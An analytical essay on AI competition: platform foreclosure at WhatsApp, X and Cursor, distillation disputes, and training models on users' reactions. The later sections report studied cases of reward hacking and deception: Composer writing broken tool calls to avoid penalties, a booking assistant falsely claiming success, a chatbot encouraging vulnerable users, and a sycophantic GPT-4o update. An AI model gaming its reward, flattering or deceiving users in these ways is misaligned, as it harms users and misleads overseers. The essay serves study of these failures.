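In March 2025 Meta added its assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in Europe. The assistant got its own button and a place in the search bar, and users could not remove it. Italy's competition authority opened a tying investigation that July. ICLE's *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents* explains that the authority feared conversations with WhatsApp's many users would improve Meta's model and make it harder for people to switch to a competitor. ICLE is a think tank that is sceptical of early intervention in AI markets.

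Meta then banned rival general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp's business interface, which companies use to exchange messages with customers. It announced the change to its terms in October 2025 and enforced it from 15 January 2026. Companies could still use AI for customer support, but Meta AI became the only general-purpose assistant in the app. The Italian authority imposed temporary measures, and the European Commission and Brazil's competition authority opened their own investigations.

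In March 2026 Meta agreed to readmit rival AI chatbots to WhatsApp for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said the fee was so high that it still kept them out (*Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, 2026). Meta also offered a month of free access in May, according to Hancock (*Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*).

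On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that applied before October 2025. The order lasts until the Commission decides the case, or June 2029 at the latest. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (European Commission, 2026) describes Meta's conduct as illegal only "at first sight", and the main investigation remains open. The Commission had used this emergency power only once before under rules dating from 2003.

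Meta argued that its business interface was for companies talking to their customers, and that general chatbots would strain its systems. It said it would appeal against the order. Chan (2026) reported in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that Meta objected to OpenAI and other very large companies getting free use of a service that many European businesses pay for. Meta also claimed that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, which the Commission had rejected, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

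That last claim is more convincing for OpenAI and Microsoft, which have plenty of other ways to reach people, than for small companies such as Luzia and Poke, which do not. In August 2025, before the ban, Todd Davies thought it would be "exceedingly hard" to prove that WhatsApp was irreplaceable, because most assistants found their users elsewhere. The argument about technical strain is weaker. Meta had allowed these assistants before and was willing to allow them again for a fee, although the fee could have paid for extra capacity.

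The usual test for favouritism cannot be applied here because a ban leaves no ranking to examine. The evidence of unequal treatment is the ban itself, which excluded every general assistant except Meta's.

### Grok's complaint about the App Store

In 2025 Musk's companies X and xAI made a similar complaint about someone else's platform when they sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas. Bonk (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI just moved to dismiss their lawsuit* that they accused Apple of suppressing apps like Grok in its App Store. They also alleged that Apple and OpenAI had conspired to monopolise the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots. Apple had built ChatGPT into its devices but did not own it, so the alleged favouritism benefited a business partner rather than Apple's own product.

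Apple said in August 2025 that its store was "designed to be fair and free of bias" and that its experts used objective criteria to choose which apps to feature. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had reached first place in the US download chart that January, after Apple announced its partnership with OpenAI, so Apple was not keeping every competitor of ChatGPT off the top of the chart. This doesn't show how Apple treated Grok, particularly in the lists its editors compile by hand.

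Apple settled in September 2026 on undisclosed terms. The court has refused to let OpenAI see the agreement, which the court considered irrelevant to the remaining claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. A jury in Fort Worth will hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026).

The lawsuit is awkward for SpaceX, which now owns both plaintiffs, because if a chatbot's placement in an app store can affect its success, so can its placement on X. SpaceX could answer that an iPhone owner depends on Apple's store for most apps, whereas someone reading X can open ChatGPT in another window.

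### The "Auto" setting in Grok Build

Programmers using Cursor, now Grok Build, can choose a model from a menu or let a setting called Auto choose for them. Favouritism is fairly easy to see in the menu, because users can compare the order, labels and prices of the models, but it is harder to see when Auto chooses.

In its 2025 documentation, Cursor told users that Auto picks the model that best fits the task and is most reliable under current demand, and that it can switch when a model's output gets worse. These criteria are sensible, but the documentation does not explain how Auto measures fit or how much weight it gives to cost. Both matter more now that SpaceX owns Cursor. SpaceX has to pay Anthropic when Auto picks an Anthropic model, but pays only to run its own model when Auto picks Grok. Software that minimised SpaceX's costs would tend to choose Grok, even if nobody had told it to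 favour the company's model.

Choosing a cheaper model can benefit the user if the tool passes on the savings. SpaceX can also point out that anyone who distrusts Auto can pick a rival's model by hand, and that programmers whose code keeps failing will leave. But many people use Auto because they don't want to compare models, so they may be slow to notice that another model would have done better.

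The incentive to favour Grok is not evidence that Auto does so. To find out, an outsider would need to know what share of tasks Auto gives to each model, how often each model succeeds on the same tasks, and what each one costs. Anyone can measure success rates by running the models side by side, but SpaceX holds the records of Auto's choices. Even a rise in Grok's share just after SpaceX bought the tool would be hard to interpret, because Grok 4.6 came out the same week and Auto might have chosen it more often on merit.

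## Closing off data and rival models

Foreclosure means denying rivals an input or access to customers that they need to compete. In input foreclosure, a company withholds something its rivals use to make their products, such as training data. In customer foreclosure, it blocks rivals from reaching buyers, as Meta allegedly did when it banned rival assistants from WhatsApp. Either can do more damage than a biased ranking. If a menu lists Grok first, a programmer can still scroll down to a rival's model, unless that model has been removed.

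### When a refusal to supply harms competition

A company can often refuse to supply another without harming anyone else. If one newspaper won't sell its archive to an AI developer, the developer can buy another newspaper's. A refusal harms competition when rivals can't find a close substitute or make one at a reasonable cost, and customers end up with higher prices or worse products. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI models. A software company that loses access to one leading model can switch to another, or to a cheap Chinese model that anyone can download.

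The refusal also has to pay. Suppose a company earns a profit F each year by selling an input to a rival. If it stops, the rival loses N customers, a share d of them move to the company's own product, and each is worth m in yearly profit. Refusing pays when:

N × d × m > F

Suppose the company would give up $50 million by refusing to sell to a rival, the rival would lose one million customers as a result, and each customer who switched to the company would be worth $100 to it. Refusing would be profitable only if more than half of the lost customers switched to the company. A rival with a good substitute might lose only 100,000 customers, who would be worth at most $10 million to the company, so the company would do better to keep selling.

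One argument for letting companies refuse to share data is that they have less reason to collect it if they have to share it with competitors. Brookings explains that in the United States, refusing to deal with a competitor is not necessarily illegal, even for a monopolist.

### X's posts

X banned outside developers from training large AI models on its posts on 4 June 2025, about ten weeks after it merged with xAI. Vidonne (2025), in *X ban using its content or API to fine-tune or train*, thought X probably wanted to keep the posts for its own models or sell them to chosen partners. In its October 2025 developer agreement, X (2025) forbids using posts to "fine-tune or train a foundation or frontier model". X can also end a developer's access for any reason, after which the developer must delete every post it holds. Meanwhile, X tells users on its help page that it may share their public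 posts and their conversations with Grok with xAI to train Grok.

The ban covers only training. A rival chatbot can still look up posts while answering a question if its developer gets X's approval and pays. OpenTweet's *X API Pay-Per-Use* lists a price of half a cent per post. X caps customers on the pay-per-use plan at 3 million posts a month, which would cost $15,000. Grok's stream of 350 million posts a day delivers that many in about 12 minutes. Companies that need more can negotiate an Enterprise plan, which has individually set prices and no fixed cap. X also gives developers who buy access to its data up to 20% of their spending back as credits for xAI's models, so its data sales help promote Grok.

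X can still sell training rights. Fortune (2024) reported that X's privacy policy would let outside "collaborators" train models on user data from 15 November 2024 unless users opted out. X may therefore be using the ban to make AI developers negotiate.

Reddit, a discussion site that does not sell a leading AI model, behaves similarly. According to TechBriefly (2025), it has an AI training deal with Google, tries to block other companies' crawlers, and has sued Anthropic for allegedly accessing the site more than 100,000 times. A platform can therefore restrict its data just to get a better price. X has that motive too, but Grok could also lose customers whenever X sells data to a rival developer. Refusing a generous offer because Grok would lose even more would be foreclosure, provided the rival had no good substitute for X's data. If the offer was worth more than Grok's likely losses,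 a refusal would suggest a mistake or a grudge instead.

### What a social network's data is worth to a model

xAI did not need X's posts to pre-train the first Grok model. The technology news site Thurrott reported in July 2024 that X's support page still said Grok "has not been pre-trained on X data". xAI had used other public text from the internet and data that human reviewers had checked.

Access to X's posts has not been decisive in the market either. Brookings cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received almost 90% of business spending on AI models at the end of 2025. Brookings did not count xAI as a significant player, although X's ban on rivals training on its posts had by then been in place for half a year. This evidence is limited because the leading companies may have trained on posts collected before the ban, and businesses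 buy models largely for code and documents, where a feed of breaking news matters little.

X's prices give a rough idea of what it thinks the posts are worth. At half a cent each, a day's 350 million posts would cost $1.75 million. A year's posts would cost about $640 million, roughly a third of X's advertising sales in 2025. A bulk buyer would surely pay less, and the price doesn't include the right to train on the posts. The price may also be far from what the posts add to a model.

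A developer could measure that directly by training two models that differ only in whether their data includes posts from X, then comparing them on the same questions. Live access is easier to test, because the developer can ask one finished model about the day's news with X search turned on and then off. I expect the second test to show a larger effect, because many other sources can replace old posts, but there may be no substitute for what an eyewitness posted ten minutes ago.

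### European inquiries into training data

For reasons unrelated to competition, privacy law restricts what X can do with posts. In July 2024 X began using public posts to train Grok unless users opted out. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X for the EU because X's European business is in Dublin, took the company to court. Engadget's *Ireland's privacy regulator is investigating X's use of public data* reports that the regulator dropped the case weeks later, after X agreed to limit its use of Europeans' data. The campaign group noyb was not satisfied and complained to regulators in nine EU countries, according to heise's *Suspected GDPR violations*.

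On 11 April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a formal inquiry into whether training Grok on Europeans' public posts was lawful and transparent. It can fine a company up to 4% of its global revenue (Reuters, *Irish regulator investigates X over use of EU personal data*, 2025). The regulator does not appear to have announced a decision yet. Switzerland's data protection authority, the FDPIC, concluded that the opt-out for the same practice was enough under Swiss law.

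heise suggests that xAI bought X partly to make training on user data legally simpler. If that is right, common ownership eased the flow of posts to Grok while privacy remained a respectable reason to refuse them to everyone else. An Irish ruling against X could take this advantage away from Grok, but it would not give rivals anything. Making X share its posts would help rivals, but more companies would then be training on what people wrote.

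Google has a similar advantage with YouTube. On 9 December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into how Google uses online content for AI. YouTube uploaders must let Google use their videos, including to train AI models, without payment. YouTube's rules forbid rival developers from training on the same videos. The Commission is also examining a complaint about Google Search, where publishers say they can't keep their articles out of AI-written answers without risking their place in the results. That complaint is mainly about how Google treats its suppliers, whereas the YouTube rule could shut out its competitors. Opening an investigation does not mean the Commission has found a breach of the law.

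### Distillation

A company can also refuse to supply an integrated owner, and AI developers have a particular reason to do so because their models can be distilled. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many requests, records the answers, and trains its own model on them. The new model can pick up some of the stronger one's abilities without its developer seeing the other company's parameters or training data.

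A coding tool is a good place to collect a rival model's outputs for training. Its customers think up the tasks, pay for the answers, and show which answers were good by keeping the code. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out that Cursor can generate a large stream of OpenAI's outputs on writing, debugging and reviewing code, which could help to train Grok. OpenAI would have trouble detecting this, because copying a model usually takes an abnormal number of requests, but the owner of a popular coding tool could simply save the answers to ordinary ones.

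### OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX over Cursor

On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* attributes the decision to two earlier breaches by Musk's companies. Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and Musk had admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. According to IDC, xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train Grok, but Cursor was not accused of misusing OpenAI's models.

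OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, but said it would not supply any future models during the notice period, including its forthcoming Astra. OpenAI argued that as AI became more capable, the company had a greater responsibility to make sure customers used Astra within its terms.

Musk replied, "I couldn't care less," but his new employees seem to have been more concerned. Shah and Kalia, in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*, reported that Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell, by then a SpaceX executive, was talking to OpenAI about a solution. Truell said Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business", according to tbreak. Rival developers could similarly say they trusted Cursor's model menu to be neutral.

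Programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by entering their own API key, a password that charges usage to their own OpenAI account. OpenAI would then have had a direct contract with each customer, which IDC thinks would have made OpenAI's rules easier to enforce. But the answers would still have appeared in SpaceX's editor, so the risk of copying would have remained. Using a key was also a poor replacement for some users. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* lists autocomplete, the Auto setting and background agents among the features that would not work with one.

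Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Reverses Course and Keeps Its Models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that OpenAI extended Cursor's access to its existing models on 12 November while the talks continued. The companies announced a new agreement on 2 December, two days after SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build. Grok Build now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the deal contains stronger protections governing how SpaceX and its customers can use OpenAI's models and their outputs. OpenAI credited "important technical progress" by the two teams. Neither company has disclosed the financial terms, and OpenAI's announcement does not explain how the protections work.

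### Why Anthropic treated Windsurf and Cursor differently

Anthropic had faced a similar choice in 2025, when OpenAI was trying to buy Windsurf, another coding tool that ran Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access. Brookings quotes Anthropic's chief science officer as saying "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". OpenAI never completed the purchase.

Anthropic kept supplying Cursor after SpaceX bought it, and within hours of OpenAI's notice it promised more computing power for Claude there. Yet Anthropic had a more direct reason than OpenAI to worry about Cursor. In January 2026, it had blocked xAI from using Claude. According to Brookings, xAI had been using Claude through Cursor to help train and test its own model.

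IDC suggests that Anthropic's need for SpaceX's data centres explains the difference. This is plausible because SpaceX can end their rental agreement at short notice. Cursor was also one of Anthropic's best customers, which alone may explain it. Either way, Anthropic did not treat a rival's ownership of a coding tool as an unacceptable risk in itself.

### Foreclosure or self-defence

The earlier calculation can include the danger of copying. Let C be the loss a supplier expects from distillation if it keeps selling. Selling is then worth only F − C, so refusing pays when:

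N × d × m > F − C

Suppose a supplier would earn $50 million by selling but lose $25 million to copying. If it refused to sell, it would avoid that loss and gain $30 million from customers who switch to it. Neither benefit alone would justify giving up the $50 million, but together they are worth $55 million. The refusal is then partly self-defence and partly foreclosure, so a regulator could not attribute it to a single motive.

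OpenAI's August decision looks like such a mixture. Musk's admission made the fear of copying reasonable, and a company with no coding tool of its own might have made the same decision. But OpenAI has one, Codex, and IDC expected it to gain from a leading competitor losing access to OpenAI's models. The December agreement suggests that OpenAI didn't need a total cutoff to protect itself, at least by then. However, SpaceX may have accepted the new limits only because OpenAI had threatened to leave.

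A restriction's scope is better evidence of its purpose than the motive a company gives for it. OpenAI forbids customers to use its outputs to develop competing models, which is roughly what a defence against distillation requires. Anthropic goes further and forbids customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service" without its approval. Brookings points out that Anthropic could apply this to a coding, legal or financial app whose maker never trains a model. That would protect sales of Anthropic's own apps without preventing anyone from copying its models. X can't justify its ban on training models on its posts as a defence against distillation, because its users wrote most of them.

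The harm from OpenAI's withdrawal would probably have been modest. Cursor would still have had Claude, Gemini and Grok, and programmers could have used OpenAI's models elsewhere. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that EU rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who leave a supplier, but don't protect them when the supplier withdraws. The danger would be greater if Anthropic and Google withdrew too. Programmers using Cursor would then have to choose between Grok and freely downloadable models, and they would lose a convenient place to compare Grok with its strongest competitors on their own work.

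## Training a model on the reactions of the platform's users

A company that owns a platform can watch how people react to its model's answers and train the next version on those reactions. Many AI companies do this with their own chatbots, so some of the problems it causes don't depend on owning a social network or a coding tool. Owning both the model and such a platform matters to the extent that it makes those problems more likely or harder to find.

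### How reactions become training

The platform records how users react to each answer, and the developer's software converts those reactions into a number called the reward. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to give highly rewarded answers. The developer releases the new version of the model to the same users, and their reactions are used to train the next version.

Turning reactions into a reward takes the most judgement because the same reaction can have different causes. A programmer may delete code because it was wrong or because the plan changed. Someone who stops replying may be satisfied or fed up. The developer must decide what reward to assign to each event, and training pushes the model toward higher reward even where that differs from what the developer wanted. When a model scores well on its training measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture,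 engineers call it reward hacking.

Suppose many users ask a chatbot to review business plans that each have a serious flaw. Answer A points out the flaw, while answer B praises the plan and suggests a better name for the company. Of the users who get A, 80% end up with a workable plan and 60% press thumbs-up. Of those who get B, 40% end up with a workable plan and 75% press thumbs-up. At first the model gives each answer half the time.

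Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its earlier behaviour. Under the standard form of that limit, training on thumbs-ups eventually multiplies the odds of B over A by:

e^((r_B − r_A)/β)

r_A and r_B are the average rewards, 0.60 and 0.75, and β sets the strength of the limit. If β is 0.05, the odds of answer B rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, and the model gives answer B 95% of the time. Thumbs-ups rise from 67.5% of answers to about 74%, so a developer who looked only at them would think the model had improved, but the share of users with a workable plan falls from 60% to about 42%.

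The same formula favours A if people prefer the answer that helps them, so training on approval can work well. It causes problems when pleasing answers get more approval than useful ones. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a general version of this for sycophancy, which means agreeing with users even when they are wrong. Training on human preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the starting model's high-reward answers.

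### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor was training its own models on users' reactions before SpaceX bought it. One of them, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit and handled over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. Showing nothing therefore earns a higher reward when that chance is below 25%.

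After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) while seeing about a fifth fewer. That is an improvement for users who find wrong suggestions distracting.

Cursor then applied a similar method to Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a round of training that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's parameters. It then runs the new version on several tests, including CursorBench, and releases it if it has not become significantly worse. Cursor can do this several times a day, so it trains the model on reactions to a recent version,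 which are a better guide to the model's current mistakes than reactions to an old one.

Cursor checked the results with an A/B test, which compares groups of users who get different versions. With the improved Composer 1.5, the number of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no margins of error for these fairly small changes. Still, a kept edit is better evidence of usefulness than a like on a social network, because programmers often run the code before keeping it. It is weaker evidence about security holes that go unnoticed for a year, because feedback to Composer usually arrived within an hour.

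Cursor also describes two cases of reward hacking. In one, the problem involved "tool calls", the instructions in a fixed format that Composer writes to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to write broken ones on tasks it would probably fail. If a success scored 1 and a failure −1, a task with a 20% chance of success would score −0.6 on average, while a broken call would bring no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

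In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and the reward didn't penalize Composer for code it didn't write. Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking too many. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward.

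Such problems can also arise without live users. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions, with rewards for correct code and extra rewards for style and communication. During training, the model began leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments. Cursor watches for habits like this and sometimes adds rewards to discourage them.

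### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more ways to cheat, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". They acknowledge that this argument depends on the reward matching what users want.

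The clarifying questions fit this argument poorly, because Cursor says it caught them through its own monitoring. The reward it had built from users' behaviour was encouraging the questions. Users also can't report failures that aren't visible to them.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on feedback from simulated users. In one experiment, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. After training, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. A real traveller would eventually discover that there was no ticket, but only after the good rating had entered the training data.

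The researchers then had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false confirmations, but the booking assistant instead learned to discourage people from travelling, which is harder to recognise as deception. The researchers used language models as the users, so the experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour but doesn't measure how often it does so in real products.

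In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave programming students ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct. Training had rewarded the model for passing two simple tests, a stand-in for the checks people usually make. After this training, its programs were barely more likely to be correct, but the students accepted wrong ones 18.3 percentage points more often. In a separate reading test, people accepted wrong answers 24.1 points more often.

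In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, however, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious faults in the experiment. In the reading test, the software cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answers to roughly 87% of the questions. The program that scored its answers was not given the stories. After they fixed this and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

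Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the programming experiment or the tests on people, although they found that the software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. The original figures are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary training makes models misleading. They still accept that training on users' reactions, rather than paid raters' judgements, creates an incentive to mislead and has caused trouble in real products.

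### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The business-plan example shows how that could happen. Suppose the reward is a weighted average of approval and usefulness, with weight w on approval. The flattering answer earns more only if:

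0.75w + 0.40(1 − w) > 0.60w + 0.80(1 − w)

The flattering answer scores higher only when w is above about 0.73. Raising w from 0.5 to 0.7 therefore leaves the useful answer ahead, but raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 puts the flattering one ahead. Several changes could each look harmless when tested separately but cross that threshold together. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the same update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

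OpenAI's checks before the release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version had liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions over the experts' doubts. It recognised the problem two days after the full release, partly from user feedback. Wide use did expose the fault, which gives Cursor's argument some support, but the users in the trial had experienced the same fault and approved of it.

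Researchers disagree about how much of a model's sycophancy comes from training on human preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) finds that it arises mainly in earlier training, when the model learns from general text and then from examples of good answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews mixed evidence, including a set of human ratings from Anthropic in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

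These findings are compatible if early training produces some flattering answers and the reward then makes them more common. *Don't Blame The Preferences* also covers the usual practice of training on people's comparisons of paired answers, which differs from adding thumbs-ups from a live product. It is good evidence against blaming users for all sycophancy, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's new reward was harmless.

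### Harm to a small group of users

An average rating can also hide serious harm to a few people. In another experiment by Williams and colleagues, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most rated sensible advice highly, but 2% had traits suggesting they were easily led and rated encouragement highly. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

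Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not reveal the change, since the model scored about the same as before training. Adding examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harm but improved the test scores, which could have given a developer false confidence.

The harmful behaviour also appeared in Gemma models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated situations were artificial, but the 2% result requires only that a few real users reward answers that hurt them. On a platform with 100 million users, 2% would be two million people.

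### Rewarding engagement

A thumbs-up expresses an opinion of the answer, but engagement can mean almost anything, including that a post made someone angry enough to reply. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured the difference between the two on Twitter (now X). In February 2023, they collected two sets of posts for each of 806 users, the first ten that Twitter's ranking would have shown them and the ten newest from accounts they followed. The users then rated the posts without knowing which set they came from.

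The posts Twitter chose expressed more anger than those in the newest-first list, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much posts typically differ). Among political posts, the gap was 0.75. Users were less keen to see Twitter's political picks than the political posts in the newest-first list, by 0.18 standard deviations, though across all posts they slightly preferred Twitter's picks, by 0.06. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what users wanted in general and a misleading one for political posts.

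Asking people what they want also has a drawback. When Milli and colleagues reordered the posts by users' stated preferences, anger and partisanship decreased, but partisanship fell mainly because users saw fewer posts from the other political side. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users generally, and the audit predates X's current ranking weights.

In that audit, people wrote the posts and software chose among them. A language model can learn to write whatever gets the most attention. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to compete for customers, voters and social media readers. In the social media task, a model wrote two posts about the same news article, and 20 simulated readers with different personalities chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write posts like the winner.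 In one version, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

After that version of the training, Qwen beat the untrained model in 57.5% of contests. The share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, despite instructions to stay truthful. The paper correctly reports this as a 188.6% increase, which amounts to about three more such posts in every hundred. Llama also won more readers, but its disinformation rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. So even in this experiment, training to win attention didn't always make a model less truthful, although harmful behaviour increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure.

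GPT-4o-mini played all the readers, and the larger GPT-4o judged which posts were harmful. El and Zou checked only the sales task with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the training made the descriptions more persuasive to humans, but not that the social media result holds for human readers. A later study, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), also found that harmful behaviour can emerge when developers train a model only to persuade. It found that safeguards can reduce the risk, so the outcome depends partly on how carefully a company trains its model.

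### Learning from popular posts

Engagement can affect a model even if nobody uses it as a reward, because it can determine which posts the model is trained on. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) further trained four models on Twitter posts. One group of posts had under 30 tokens each and over 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The other had over 100 tokens each and no such reactions. Both groups contained about the same amount of text.

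A Llama model trained on the long, ignored posts scored 72.1% on school science questions, compared with 57.2% after training on the short, popular ones. On a test of finding common words in a long text, the scores were 83.7% and 52.3%. The models trained on popular posts often skipped steps in their reasoning. Further training on ordinary instructions helped, but a gap of 17.3 percentage points remained on the science questions.

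When Xing and colleagues sorted posts by popularity alone, the science score fell by 16.6 points, compared with 10 points when they sorted only by length. This suggests that the decline doesn't happen only because short posts teach a model to give short answers.

A developer would be unlikely to train this way, since a large model is trained on far more than tweets. When popular posts made up 20% of the additional training data instead of all of it, the science score was 71.2%, almost the same as with none. The experiment gives developers good reason not to choose X's most popular posts as training text, but it doesn't show that training on X has damaged Grok. A rival that bought the same posts would face the same risk.

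### Meta's chat characters

The closest published example of a company training its own model for engagement on its own platforms comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested eight versions, giving each to a random group of users for a week. Seven increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much those users engaged with them.

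Meta based the model's main reward on the choices of paid annotators, who compared answers by how engaging they were. It also trained software to predict whether a user would reply within ten minutes or press thumbs-up, and used the predictions to help select training examples. Nie and colleagues found these user signals noisy and consider using them directly in reinforcement learning an unsolved problem.

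As engagement rose, the model also got better at following its character's instructions, breaking them in 5.8% of cases by version 8, down from 26.6% in version 2. But version 7 scored only 50.5% on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model Meta had started from. That loss would matter in an assistant that people use for homework, though it may not matter much in a chat character. Public reactions can't have caused it, because version 7 came before the public launch.

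Version 12 of Meta's model was a case of reward hacking. In comparisons on users' conversations, Meta's reward model preferred its answers over the previous version's 70.7% of the time, which was unusually high, but the amount of engagement fell by 2.9%. The model had also started using far more emojis. Meta corrected the problem in the next versions and now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning. Meta had a strong reason to fix this fault because it reduced engagement, but the same test would not have detected a fault that increased engagement, such as flattery that kept lonely people talking.

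### What common ownership adds

Any developer that trains a model on approval can get a model that seeks approval. OpenAI's flattering update did not require a social network, and the simulated experiments had no platform owner. A company that owns both the model and the platform differs in what it gains from particular reactions and in who else can check the results.

The owner chooses which reactions count in training, and it can also design the buttons that users react with. If X put a like button under Grok's answers but no way to report a mistake, the data would contain many likes and few corrections. A developer using someone else's platform would have to train on whatever reactions that platform recorded and agreed to share.

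The owner may also profit directly from engagement. A company that sells a chatbot for a fixed monthly fee pays for the computing behind every extra message, and benefits from the message only if it makes the customer more likely to renew. A social network funded by advertising can earn money from the extra time users spend on it, and SpaceX expects Grok to increase engagement on X. Other developers have a weaker form of the same incentive, since *Don't Blame The Preferences* points out that developers in general tend to benefit when sycophantic models keep users engaged.

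Common ownership also means that no independent company holds the records of how users react to the model. Suppose programmers kept deleting code written by one developer's model. An independent company running the coding tool would see this and could send their requests to a different model, or tell its customers why it had stopped recommending the first. If the developer also owns the tool, the people who know about the failure work for the company that would lose sales by announcing it.

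Outside testing is a poor substitute for those records. Williams and colleagues note that only the company training a model can test it on the conversations it learned from, where targeted harm is most likely to appear. If a model mistreats 2% of users, a tester who studies 20 randomly chosen users has a 67% chance of missing all of the mistreated ones (0.98²⁰). With 100 users the chance falls to 13%, but an outsider would need access to a random sample of the platform's users.

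Owning both the model and the platform can also improve feedback. The owner of a code editor can check whether its model's code is still in place a week later, and so can reward lasting usefulness instead of immediate approval. Cursor and Meta also voluntarily published failures that outsiders would have struggled to discover.

None of these studies isolates the effect of ownership, because they vary the reward, the training data or the model, but never who owns the platform. A direct test would have two teams each choose a reward for training the same model with the same group of users, with only one team sharing in the platform's profits. Independent judges would then compare how useful the two resulting models were.

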